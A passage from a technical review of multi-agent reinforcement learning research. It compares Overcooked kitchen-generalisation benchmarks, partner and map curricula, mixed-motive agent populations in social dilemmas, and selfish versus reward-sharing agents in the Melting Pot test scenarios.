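The cooperator also uses this information. In one situation in Coordination Ring, it holds an onion while the upper pot contains two onions and the nearer right-hand pot contains one. With a well-trained partner, it drops the onion in the nearer pot and leaves the partner to supply the next onion. With a partner from early in training, it tends to walk to the upper pot so that at least one soup gets cooked. Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly the cooperator's actions in the same state depended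 on the partner's training stage. The dependence was larger than chance for all eight cooperators in all five kitchens.

However, Zhang and colleagues say that $z$ captures a partner's broad skill level and not what that partner intends to do. The cooperator could therefore correctly identify its partner as an expert and still misjudge which way round the loop the partner will go.

### What counts as a new kitchen

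Zhang and colleagues took their kitchens from Jha and colleagues' generator, so the results of both studies depend on how much the generator's test kitchens differ from its training kitchens.

The number of possible kitchens is enormous, but they all have the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, either upright or turned by 90 degrees, so there are only ten floor plans. An agent tested in Counter Circuit has already seen the central block and the narrow loop around it many times in training. Only the particular arrangement of onions, plates, pots and counters is new, and a training kitchen may differ from the test kitchen by the position of a single item.

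Some of the differences make the test harder. The generator always places two of everything in the training maps, but Counter Circuit has only one plate pile and one delivery counter.

The 100 additional kitchens come from the training generator, so they test whether an agent can handle more examples of the same kind, as the held-out maps in McKee and colleagues' experiment did. The test is hard enough that the single-map agents failed it completely, but it doesn't show what would happen in a kitchen with an unfamiliar shape.

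The rules also stay the same, as every kitchen has onion soup, the same six actions and the same reward for a delivery. Jha and colleagues use "new task" to mean the same objects in different places. An agent never has to learn another recipe, or find out that its partner now gains from something that reduces the agent's own score.

The generator also does not guarantee that cooks need each other. In the kitchens based on Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the whole floor is connected and at least one of every item is within reach, so a cook can make soup alone. In the two divided layouts, whether cooks need to pass things across depends on where the generator places the items. As in McKee and colleagues' kitchens, a higher score can therefore come from better individual cooking.

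### The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge

*The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2024) presents a much harder test. Its generator creates kitchens without using existing floor plans, placing up to 15 walls and one or two of each item. Agents are tested in the five standard kitchens and in 32 others made by mirroring, rotating and squeezing simpler designs.

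The researchers compared four ways of choosing training kitchens. Methods that adjust the training maps to the agent's progress are called curricula.

- Domain randomisation uses a new random kitchen each time.
- Prioritised level replay, or PLR, keeps random kitchens from which the agent seems to have most left to learn, and returns to them.
- ACCEL also keeps such kitchens, but edits them by moving items or adding and removing walls.
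- PAIRED trains a third network to design kitchens. It rewards this designer when one of two learning teams does much better than the other, which favours kitchens that are hard but possible.

Each method trained for about 400 million steps with five seeds. The table shows the average self-play score with the best of three network designs. An "oracle" trained directly in the five standard kitchens serves as a comparison.

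| Training | Five standard kitchens | 32 transformed kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 4.21 | 13.1 |
| PLR | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| ACCEL | 0.61 | 0.9 |
| PAIRED | 13.12 | 19.9 |
| Oracle | 216.76 | not reported |

Each soup is worth 20 points, so the scores in the standard kitchens amount to about two soups every three games for agents trained with the best curriculum and nearly eleven per game for the oracle. The curriculum-trained agents were playing with their own training partners, so their failure came from the unfamiliar kitchens.

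Ruhdorfer and colleagues then tested the agents with unfamiliar partners. For each standard kitchen, they trained 24 partners by fictitious co-play, at three skill levels. The next table gives the average scores for the PAIRED agents, the oracle, and a cook that moves at random.

| Kitchen | Random cook | PAIRED | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 66.0 | 72.2 | 120.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 7.4 | 45.7 | 126.4 |
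| Coordination Ring | 20.5 | 24.0 | 59.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 2.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 |
| Counter Circuit | 8.9 | 11.7 | 22.6 |

A random cook earns 66 points in Cramped Room because its partner can do nearly everything alone. The PAIRED agents barely outscored a random cook except in Asymmetric Advantages. Across the five kitchens they averaged about 31 points with strangers, more than the 13 they earned with their own partners, presumably because the strangers knew the kitchen and did most of the cooking. The results were similar with partners trained with the maximum-entropy bonus.

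The oracle also did badly with unfamiliar partners, averaging about 70 points compared with 217 when paired with itself. Some of that drop comes from the less skilled partners in the pool, but its score in Counter Circuit fell from 142 to 23, so knowing the kitchen was far from enough to work well with someone else.

Jha and colleagues object that this generator doesn't prevent impossible kitchens. Ruhdorfer and colleagues deliberately didn't check solvability, following earlier work on curricula, so that the quality of the kitchens would depend on each method. They found that about a quarter of random kitchens were unsolvable and that many others needed long, inefficient routes.

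The objection is fair but seems too small to explain the result, because even if agents learn nothing in a quarter of the kitchens, three quarters of the 400 million steps are still usable. Jha and colleagues' agents also trained more than seven times as long, in rooms shaped like the test kitchens. McKee and colleagues' agents learned to cook in new kitchens with random walls, but only after 3 billion steps in kitchens checked for solvability, and their training and test maps came from the same generator. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

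In a 2025 revision, Ruhdorfer and colleagues responded that training on variations of the five standard kitchens assumes access to the test. To show the consequences, they retrained Jha and colleagues' agents and tested them in the 32 transformed kitchens. The agents' average score was 0.46, or one soup in more than 40 games, which was lower than the scores of both PAIRED and domain randomisation.

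They call this analysis preliminary and give few details of the retraining, and even PAIRED made only about one soup per game in the same kitchens. If the result holds up, the many-map agents, like the single-map agents that scored zero in generated kitchens, can handle the variations they have practised but not a room of a different shape.

### Choosing the map and the partner together

Pairing maps with partners at random is wasteful because many pairs are too easy or too hard to learn from. Two groups have tried to choose the pairs deliberately.

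*Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto et al., 2025) starts from E3T's noisy partner and argues that a fixed amount of noise is wrong for most of training, because the agent learns more from a competent partner early on and needs a less predictable one later. The researchers therefore draw a new share of randomness, from 0 to 1, for each candidate partner, and sometimes make its random moves favour certain actions. They play several games with each candidate and keep those with which the agent's scores vary most. If the agent always succeeds or always fails with a partner, its scores don't vary and it has little to learn.

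This method averaged 94.4 points in the standard kitchens, against 76.8 for E3T. The test partners included hand-written programs and agents trained to be incompatible with one another. Without the partner-selection step, the method still averaged 90.0, so most of the gain came from varying the noise. Jha and colleagues fixed their noise at 0.5 throughout, which may be another reason their combination failed.

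When kitchens vary too, some offer much higher scores than others, so the researchers divide the variance by the square of the average score. This changes which pairs the method prefers. Suppose that two cooks deliver one soup with probability $p$ and otherwise none. The variance is $400p(1-p)$, which is highest when they succeed half of the time. After the division it becomes

$$\frac{400p(1-p)}{(20p)^2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

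The score is 1 when the agents succeed half of the time, 9 when they succeed one time in ten, and higher still when success is rarer. The joint version therefore favours combinations that nearly always fail, and its score is undefined for a kitchen where nobody delivers a soup. Ruhdorfer and colleagues nevertheless report that it outperformed the alternatives on the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge.

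In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) select pairs of kitchens and partners directly by low score. They generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding algorithm to check that a cook could reach every item. The partners are frozen earlier versions of the learning agent, and each has a list of the kitchens where it and the learning agent scored lowest together. Training favours the partner whose list contains the lowest score, and then the lowest-scoring kitchens on that list.

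Earlier curricula mostly used regret, the gap between the best possible score and the one the agent achieved. You et al. found that the plain score worked better in all five of their test kitchens, and they argue that regret doesn't capture how well two players coordinate. But an impossible kitchen has the lowest score, even though its regret is zero because nobody could do better there. Without the solvability check, such kitchens would fill the lists.

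The test kitchens came from another research group's earlier study, so they are less familiar to the agents than held-out kitchens from the training generator would be. When paired with a network fitted to human play, the method beat MAESTRO (a curriculum over maps and opponents designed for competitive games), domain randomisation and a form of prioritised replay in all five kitchens. Each method had only three training runs. The training partners were earlier copies of a single learner and probably shared its conventions, so the lead over the map-only methods may come more from practice with less skilled partners than with partners who have different conventions.

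## Experiments with mixed populations in social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, unlike in the shared-reward kitchens, an agent can gain by exploiting its varied partners. Adding agents to a population may not change how they treat one another, and in HarvestPatch it had no detectable effect on rewards. Other researchers have therefore mixed agents that learn from different rewards or added co-players with fixed strategies.

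### Agents with different target splits

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for the way a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. In their 2020 study of HarvestPatch, McKee and colleagues turned this into a number. The rewards in a group define an angle for each player $i$:

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the player's own reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. The angle is 0° if the player got everything, 45° if it got the same as the others on average, and 90° if it got nothing. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}}$ and learns to maximise

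$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\mathrm{SVO}} - \theta(R)\right|$$

where $w$ sets the penalty for missing the target. An agent with a 90° target is close to an altruist, although its own apples still count.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, with five playing in each episode. They used HarvestPatch and a second game, Cleanup, in which apples grow in an orchard only while a nearby river stays fairly clean. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each player does best if somebody else goes. In both games, players could fire a beam that took 50 points from its target and 1 point from the player who fired it.

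In a uniform population, all agents had the same target of 0°, 45° or 90°. In a mixed population, each agent's target came from a bell curve centred somewhere between 15° and 75°. Each game had 12 uniform and 80 mixed populations. The table gives the collective return, followed by equality on a scale where 1 means equal shares.

| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
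| Uniform | 0° | 588 / 0.90 | −10 / 0.16 |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 / 0.97 | 1 / 0.54 |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 / 0.90 | 0 / 0.34 |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 / 0.94 | 2 / 0.40 |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6 / 0.38 |
| Mixed | 60° | 861 / 0.91 | 319 / 0.64 |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |

In HarvestPatch, the best mixed populations collected a quarter less reward than the uniform altruists but shared it much more evenly. In Cleanup, they collected more than three times as much as the altruists and also shared it more evenly.

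The altruists' inequality arises because an agent with a 90° target does best when the others get the apples, but if every agent holds back, nobody gets any. Most agents in these populations learned to work for the rest, and a few learned to collect nearly all the apples.

These figures don't isolate the effect of mixing, because the average target changes too. McKee and colleagues trained no uniform population with a 75° target and no mixed population with an average target of 90°. The two kinds share only one average, 45°, where the mixed populations collected 98 points more in HarvestPatch, about one and a half standard errors, and both kinds collected almost nothing in Cleanup. Generous targets that stop short of complete altruism may therefore produce the high returns seen at 75° even without variety.

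McKee and colleagues also compared the median return, which a few rich agents can't inflate. It was higher in the mixed populations in both games ($p < 0.001$ in HarvestPatch and $p = 0.020$ in Cleanup). But this test compared all the mixed populations with all the uniform ones, and a third of the uniform ones were selfish and another third were the very unequal altruists. Comparing mixed populations that had wider and narrower spreads of targets is a closer test of variety. In HarvestPatch, a wider spread went with a slightly higher median when the average target was high (interaction $p = 0.030$). In Cleanup, there was no clear effect ($p = 0.30$).

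The spreads were also small. With an average of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°, about two thirds of the agents have targets between 67.5° and 82.5°, so most agents in these populations are generous to a similar degree.

In one high-scoring mixed population per game, agents with higher targets left the last apple in a patch uneaten more often and kept further from other players in HarvestPatch, and cleaned more of the river in Cleanup. Their co-players also tended to earn more relative to them, so the more generous agents were partly supporting the rest. McKee and colleagues conclude that mixed populations develop more general policies, but they tested each agent only with members of its own population, in the game where it had trained.

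### Learning a selfish reply to mixed motives

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested agents with unfamiliar co-players. They trained a selfish agent against a pool of agents with different motives.

Madhushani and colleagues trained their pool agents with a simpler reward, $r_i\cos\theta + \bar{r}_{-i}\sin\theta$, which combines the agent's own reward with the average reward of the others. Four agents had angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°, a much wider range than in the earlier study. The negative angle makes an agent competitive, because it gains when others lose. A second pool contained only selfish agents. They then froze both pools and trained a new selfish agent with each.

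Three of the games were for two players, who collected green resources to cooperate or red ones to defect. When one player hit the other with a beam, both received a payoff that depended on what they were carrying. The payoffs followed the prisoner's dilemma and two other standard games:

- In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays best, but cooperating alone pays nothing and defecting is safe.
- In chicken, mutual defection pays nothing, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and the best reply to a cooperator is to defect.

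The fourth game, Externality Mushrooms, had five players, who could eat mushrooms that rewarded the eater, everybody or only the others. The pool for this game had a fifth agent, with an angle of 90°.

The test co-players came from Leibo and colleagues' Melting Pot suite. In each test scenario, the best agent scored 1 and the worst 0, and the table shows averages over scenarios. The last two columns are for agents that also trained with earlier checkpoints of the pool, as in fictitious co-play.

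| Game | Mixed-motive pool | Selfish pool | Mixed-motive pool with checkpoints | Selfish pool with checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.830 | 0.847 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.668 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.702 | 0.783 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.846 |

The mixed-motive pool produced the better agent in two of the eight comparisons, by 0.020 and 0.007. Each result is an average over three training runs, and the published table gives no margins of error. The scores count only the tested agent's own reward, so they don't show whether its co-players did better or worse, or how evenly the group shared rewards.

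The agents' behaviour explains part of the pattern. In the stag hunt, agents trained with the mixed-motive pool learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, while those trained with the selfish pool learned to defect against everybody. In chicken, agents trained with the mixed-motive pool learned to yield to defectors and exploit co-players they recognised as cooperators, which is sensible for a selfish player.

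In the prisoner's dilemma, every member of the mixed-motive pool had learned either to always cooperate or to always defect. Because none of them reciprocated, defection was the best reply to all of them, as expected from the earlier calculation of which pools reward reciprocity. The new agent learned to always defect, which does badly against the test co-players that punish defection.

Agents trained with the selfish pool also always defected, yet they scored 0.039 higher, or 0.081 higher with checkpoints. Madhushani and colleagues do not explain this difference, which may be due to faster collecting or chance. It is larger than the mixed-motive pool's advantage of 0.020 in the stag hunt, so that advantage is weak evidence.

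### Sharing rewards at random during training

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, changed the agents' motives from episode to episode instead of giving each agent a permanent one. At the start of an episode, the training program splits the players into random groups and draws random weights within each group. Player $i$ then learns from

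$$\hat{r}_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, r_j$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the weight that player $i$ puts on player $j$'s reward. The weights in each row add up to 1, and players outside the group have weight 0. Each player sees a noisy copy of the weights, along with how noisy it is. The noise differs between players, so one may see almost exactly who shares rewards with whom while another has to judge by behaviour.

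In Baker's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator loses 2. Suppose an agent puts weight $s$ on the other player's reward and $1-s$ on its own. Against a cooperator, defecting gives $4(1-s) - 2s = 4 - 6s$ and cooperating gives 2, so cooperation is better when $s$ exceeds one third. The threshold is the same against a defector.

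Two players share a group in half of the episodes, and the random weight exceeds one third in three quarters of those. A given player therefore gains by cooperating in three eighths of all episodes, even in a single round. During training, an agent keeps meeting both natural cooperators and natural defectors, often without being able to tell them apart, which gives it a reason to copy what the other player does.

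The random draws can produce the ordinary selfish game, in which every player's weight is entirely on its own reward and there is no noise. Baker could therefore test the agents on purely selfish rewards. Agents trained only on selfish rewards defected throughout. Agents trained with random sharing cooperated with copies of themselves over ten rounds, and they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated.

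Cooperation depended on the players having different information. When both saw the same noisy copy of the weights, they ended in mutual defection. When their copies differed but were equally noisy, they learned to cooperate, but often kept cooperating with a program that never did. Occasionally replacing a player with one of its own earlier versions also made reciprocity much more stable.

Baker then tried larger games, again testing with selfish rewards:

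- Three players took turns at the prisoner's dilemma while the third watched. An agent that had only watched until the last round defected more against a constant defector than against a constant cooperator, although it had never played either.
- In a five-player game where two players earn points by choosing each other, agents trained with random sharing formed stable pairs. Selfish agents formed none.
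- In Oasis, a simulated world with enough food for two of its three players, agents trained with random sharing lived longer on average. With enough noise in training, up to 90 per cent of the deaths in an episode fell on one player, because the other two had formed a coalition and kept it from the food.
- In Cleanup and Harvest, random sharing gave collective returns similar to those of earlier methods, and the noise made no difference.

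The average reward in Oasis rose as two agents cooperated, but the cooperation consisted partly of excluding the third.

In these experiments, agents that learned to cooperate under shared rewards kept cooperating when each received only its own reward. This is a demanding test, and neither of the studies of social value orientation included it. But Baker tested the agents in the same games they had trained in, so the experiments don't show whether reciprocity learned in one game carries over to another.

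### Learners trained against random fixed strategies

Weis and colleagues used selfish rewards throughout and varied the opponents. Their agents played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. Mutual cooperation therefore earns each player 1 point per round, and mutual defection earns 0.

A learning agent spends half of its games with another learner and half with a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learner is not told which kind of opponent it has, but it can infer the opponent's strategy because its recurrent network processes the whole history of the game.

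Weis and colleagues trained agents with advantage actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with a method they introduced. The new method trains the network to predict the next action, observation and reward, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and makes the agent more likely to choose actions with better simulated results. With both methods, learners in the mixed pool came to cooperate with one another.

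To find out why, they separated the process into steps:

1. They trained an agent against fixed strategies only, and it learned to find the best reply within a game, as described earlier.
2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort, meaning that it made cooperation worthwhile for the frozen agent while keeping the larger share of the gains.
3. They trained two extorting agents against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation within a game, and training then reinforced the change.
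4. In the mixed pool, the same agents adapt to fixed strategies and face other learners, so all of these pressures act together.

A simple strategy illustrates extortion, though the trained agents may have used a different one. Suppose one player, the extorter, cooperates with probability 0.7 after the other player cooperates and never after the other player defects. Each time the other player cooperates, it loses 1 point immediately and gains 1.4 points on average in the next round, so it does best to cooperate every time. It then earns an average of 0.4 points per round, while the extorter earns 1.3.

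If two players follow this rule without changing it, cooperation soon dies out. But each would gain by cooperating more than the rule prescribes. If both learn, training pushes them to cooperate more, which is how mutual extortion can turn into cooperation. The process can also reverse, because a player gains by defecting against an opponent that cooperates unconditionally. This may be why some runs of step 3 with actor-critic agents moved towards cooperation and then fell back to mutual defection.

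In experiments with ten random seeds, two changes to the pool removed the cooperation. In the first, the learner received at the start either the opponent's five probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner, so it no longer had to infer anything from play. The learners ended in mutual defection, probably because an agent with this information can adapt to fixed strategies and still defect against every learner, so other learners cannot extort it.

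Weis and colleagues' second change was to remove the fixed strategies, and the learners again ended in mutual defection. For the prediction-based method, they also replaced the pretraining games with random moves, so only the actor-critic result shows the effect of removing the fixed strategies alone.

The experiments cover one game with one set of payoffs and no map. They show cooperation between learners from the same pool, but not whether the agents would cooperate in a new game or with learners trained differently.

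The agents mostly defected against opponents that turned out to have a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat. An agent loses 1 point by cooperating, and it recovers that point in the next round only if cooperating raises the opponent's chance of cooperating by more than one half. This holds for only one in eight fixed strategies with random probabilities. An agent looking just one round ahead therefore does better by defecting against most of the pool, including strategies that cooperate nearly all the time. The same training taught agents to cooperate with one another and to exploit unconditional cooperators.

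### Members that others exploit

In these populations the researchers decided who played whom. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) instead let agents choose their partners in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, and found that some types sought out the players that exploited them.

Tennant and colleagues built populations of 16 agents from nine types. One type was selfish, and the other eight learned from rewards based on moral ideas or their opposites. For example, a utilitarian agent learned from the sum of both players' payoffs, and an agent trained to be kind gained 5 points whenever it cooperated. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each other type. In every episode, each agent saw the others' last moves, chose a partner and played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. They ran 30,000 episodes and repeated each experiment 20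 times.

The populations with a utilitarian or kind majority reached about 70 per cent cooperation. The population whose majority followed a rule against betraying cooperators reached about 60 per cent, although the rule-followers almost always cooperated. They lost 5 points for defecting against a player that had just cooperated, and nothing else changed their reward. They learned to choose partners that usually defected.

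This choice makes sense given how they learned. Agents moved at random in 5 per cent of rounds, so a rule-follower defected by accident in about 2.5 per cent. With a cooperative partner, these accidents reduced its reward by an average of 0.125 points per round. With a habitual defector, they didn't reduce its reward, and neither did the payoff it lost to the defector. The defectors did especially well in this population, and the rule-followers earned the lowest game payoffs of any type. More generally, agents with rewards that favoured cooperation earned less in the game than selfish or hostile ones.

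Mixed populations could also make selfish agents more cooperative. When most agents were rewarded for equal payoffs, selfish agents cooperated in about 40 per cent of rounds. In most other populations, they usually defected. Even with a utilitarian majority, their cooperation fell to about 10 per cent in the second half of training.

All nine populations were mixed, so the experiment has no uniform population to compare them with. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when they could choose their partners, and Tennant and colleagues describe that population as purely selfish. Selfish agents seek out cooperators, so agents with a record of cooperating get chosen for more games. Some of the moral types in the later study sought out defectors, which weakens the incentive to cooperate.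 This could explain why selfish agents in the mixed populations defected more, but the two experiments also differ in other ways.

### Why these results can't be pooled

All of these populations could be called diverse, but the researchers changed different things:

| What varied | Reward of the tested agents | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents, in HarvestPatch | Selfish | Agents from populations of several sizes |
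| Target split, in McKee and colleagues | Includes a penalty for missing the target | Their own population |
| Motives of frozen partners, in Madhushani and colleagues | Selfish | Unfamiliar co-players |
| Reward sharing in each episode, in Baker | Selfish at test time | Copies and fixed programs |
| Fixed strategies alongside learners, in Weis and colleagues | Selfish | Learners from the pool and fixed strategies |
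| Moral rewards, in Tennant and colleagues | Different for each type | Their own population |

Adding more agents, changing their motives and introducing different fixed strategies are separate treatments. Adding selfish agents does not change how each agent is rewarded. Changing the rewards gives agents a new reason to show restraint, but their cooperation may last only as long as the new rewards do, which is why Baker's test with selfish rewards matters. Fixed strategies do not change how agents are rewarded, but they change which behaviour earns the most reward. Averaging results across the three treatments would combine answers to different questions. The studies also measured success differently, by collective return, rate of cooperation or the tested agent's own score.

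*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) varies only the learning rate, which sets how far an agent's strategy moves at each update. When all agents had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection, with payoffs near zero. When the rates varied at random between 0.01 and 0.39, the population settled on generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. Because the average rate was the same in both cases, this is a cleaner test of variety than the comparison of uniform and mixed targets. But these agents also learned together, so the result doesn't show how they would treat newcomers.

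The two most similar experiments gave opposite results. Both trained selfish agents with varied opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Madhushani and colleagues' agents played only frozen opponents, none of which reciprocated, and always defected. Weis and colleagues' agents played half of their games against other learners, which could respond to extortion by changing their behaviour, and they cooperated with other learners. Adding learners to Madhushani and colleagues' frozen pool, or removing them from the test games of Weis and colleagues' agents, would help show whether the opponents' strategies or their ability to learn made the difference.

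## Held-out test scenarios and contests

A shared set of held-out tests would make studies of mixed populations easier to compare. Image recognition has long had such sets. Leibo and colleagues built one for groups of agents, called Melting Pot, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) enlarged it.

### How Melting Pot tests agents

Each test, called a scenario, has two parts. The substrate is the game's map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of bots that the test designers trained in advance. The agents under test, called focal agents, fill the remaining places.

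Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but the agents meet the bots only in the test, and they don't learn during it. If $F$ is the set of $m$ focal players and $R_i$ is the expected total reward of player $i$, the result is the focal per-capita return:

$$\bar{R}_F = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in F} R_i$$

The rewards of the bots don't count. Scenarios differ in how many places the focal agents fill:

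- In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots. This usually tests whether a group's cooperation survives a few strangers.
- In visitor mode, the bots outnumber the focal agents, who often have to work out the local convention and follow it.
- Some scenarios have equal numbers of each.
- In universalization mode there are no bots, and copies of a single focal agent fill every place.

The test program draws each focal player independently from the trained group, which penalises a fixed division of labour. Suppose a group of seven has learned to rely on one member to do all the cleaning. If a scenario has four focal places, the probability that the cleaner fills none of them is $(6/7)^4$, or 54 per cent.

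To make the bots, the designers reward agents for particular events, such as collecting one kind of resource. For more complicated behaviour, they train several simple skills and write rules for switching between them. One bot, for example, cleans a river only while other players are cleaning it.

The original suite has 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with two to 16 players. Melting Pot 2.0 has more than 50 substrates and more than 250 scenarios, and it lets players in the same game have different roles. In both versions, agents know the substrate beforehand. They can't in general move from one substrate to another, because their observations and available actions may differ. Melting Pot therefore tests cooperation with new co-players but not on new maps, unlike the generated kitchens in Overcooked.

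### A visitor among cooperators

One scenario is set in an eight-player version of the prisoner's dilemma that Madhushani and colleagues used, where collecting green resources counts as cooperation and collecting red ones as defection. A single focal agent joins seven bots that mostly collect green.

When one player hits another with the beam, both receive points based on the resources they have collected, where green means cooperation and red means defection. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player with a mixed collection gets a weighted average of these payoffs. For example, a player with three red resources and one green one gets $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 3 = 3.75$ points against a player with only green, who gets 0.75.

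The player with the lower payoff then loses its resources and leaves the game for 200 of the 1,000 steps. If the payoffs are equal, the player who fired stays.

Leibo and colleagues trained eight agents together in this substrate for a billion steps each, using OPRE, an algorithm designed for multi-agent games. In one version, each agent learned from its own reward. In the other, which they call prosocial, each learned from the group's average reward. A selfish agent earned 28.2 points as the visitor, and a prosocial agent earned 5.5.

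On the suite's scale, which runs from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best, the worst here was an agent that acted at random, with 1.9 points. The best was an "exploiter", an agent trained in the test scenario itself, with 55.7. The selfish agent's score is therefore

$$\frac{28.2 - 1.9}{55.7 - 1.9} = 0.49$$

and the reward-sharing agent's is 0.07.

Defecting against a cooperator earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3, so the payoffs alone can't account for a fivefold difference. A defector also wins the encounter, stays in the game and keeps its resources for the next one. A score of 28.2 is equivalent to about seven encounters at 4 points each, while 5.5 is equivalent to about two at 3 points each.

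Leibo and colleagues describe exploiting the cooperators as a rational visitor's goal in this scenario. Each time a visitor defects, the pair earns 4 points in total instead of 6, so the agent with the higher test score lowers the pair's total more.

### Selfish agents against reward-sharing agents

The same comparison in four games gives the following focal returns for OPRE agents. In the stag hunt, a player gets 4 points for hunting stag with another stag hunter, nothing for hunting stag with a hare hunter, and 2 points for hunting hare, whatever the other player does. Commons Harvest has 16 players and the same regrowth rules as HarvestPatch.

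| Game | Co-players | Selfish | Reward-sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Own training group | 7.1 | 22.8 |
| | One visitor, seven cooperators | 28.2 | 5.5 |
| | Six residents, two defectors | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| Stag hunt | Own training group | 29.5 | 41.6 |
| | One visitor, seven stag hunters | 34.1 | 16.4 |
| | One visitor, seven hare hunters | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| Cleanup | Own training group | 0.0 | 72.8 |
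| | Three visitors, four altruists | 330.6 | 290.7 |
| | Four residents, three free riders | 0.0 | 18.7 |
| Commons Harvest | Own training group | 16.2 | 64.0 |
| | 14 residents, two greedy bots | 16.1 | 23.7 |
| | Ten residents, six greedy bots | 16.7 | 10.4 |

The reward-sharing agents did better than the selfish agents in all four games when playing with their own training group, but lost much of that advantage among strangers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two defectors in a group of eight cut their return by more than two thirds, to slightly below that of the selfish agents. In Commons Harvest, they could cope with two greedy bots but not six. They did worst in the stag hunt among hare hunters, where they kept hunting stag and earned almost nothing.

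Leibo and colleagues explain that these agents learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. Because every co-player shared their reward, the agents never trained with one that could gain by cheating them. Training with some selfish partners might have prevented this, but the benchmark runs didn't include that condition. Each agent trained with just enough other agents to fill the game.

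An agent can score low without being exploited. In the prisoner's dilemma with seven cooperators, the reward-sharing visitor lost points mainly by declining to defect. Defecting also earned more points among bots that retaliate, some of which cooperated until players had defected on them twice, then defected against everybody. A selfish visitor earned 46.8 points among these bots and a reward-sharing one earned 7.5, possibly because a visitor with seven partners can defect on each of them before the retaliation spreads.

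The result with the stag hunters is harder to explain. Hunting stag with them is the best reply, yet the reward-sharing agents earned only half as much as the selfish ones. The rule about who stays in the game may explain this, because it gives agents that learn from their own reward an incentive to fire first, while those that learn from the group's average have hardly any.

In Cleanup, selfish agents trained with OPRE never learned to clean the river and earned nothing together, but among altruistic bots they earned 330.6 points each, almost all of it from the bots' work. Free-riding is less objectionable in this scenario than cheating in the prisoner's dilemma, since the altruists rarely eat apples themselves and the group collects most when the visitors only eat. Reward-sharing agents trained with the other two algorithms, A3C and V-MPO, beat their selfish counterparts here, so the OPRE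 result doesn't show that selfishness is an advantage in this scenario.

Leibo and colleagues also measured how the bots fared, leaving out purely competitive games and scenarios in which the bots were a minority. Although the selfish agents scored higher on the official measure, the bots earned more on average with reward-sharing visitors. The exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that the reward-sharing agents hadn't learned to play. In the game of chicken, the bots earned much more with reward-sharing visitors, but their rewards were slightly less equal.

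Selfish agents also outscored reward-sharing ones on average across the suite in both versions of Melting Pot, but Agapiou and colleagues report that reward-sharing agents did best in the later version's Cleanup, prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and two of its Commons Harvest games. They changed the scenarios, the tuning and parts of the algorithms between versions, so the reversal in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt cannot be attributed to any one change.

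The ranking of the algorithms changed as well. V-MPO came first and A3C last in 2021, but A3C, renamed ACB, came first in 2022. Agapiou and colleagues think the main reason is a component that rescales rewards, which only V-MPO had in the earlier tests. If one component can change the ranking, a small lead on this suite is weak evidence for any theory of why an agent cooperates.

### When the scores mislead

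Even apart from exploitation, the normalised scores can mislead, because 0 and 1 depend on how well the reference agents did. The exploiters were meant as a rough upper limit but sometimes failed. In the Cleanup scenario with free riders, the exploiter did no better than an agent acting at random, so the scale makes the other agents look better than they were. In a game about collecting coins, the random agent scored so far below zero that every trained agent looked good by comparison, but Agapiou and colleagues watched the agents play and found that none had learned to cooperate.

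A visitor can also score well without helping if the bots it joins are competent. In one of the 2021 kitchens, a visitor joined three bots that each did all the cooking tasks alone. A random agent scored 247.8 and the best trained agent scored 252.7, although the trained agents had never delivered a soup with their own group. In a similar test in the 2022 version, the random agent scored higher than all the others because it stayed out of the bots' way.

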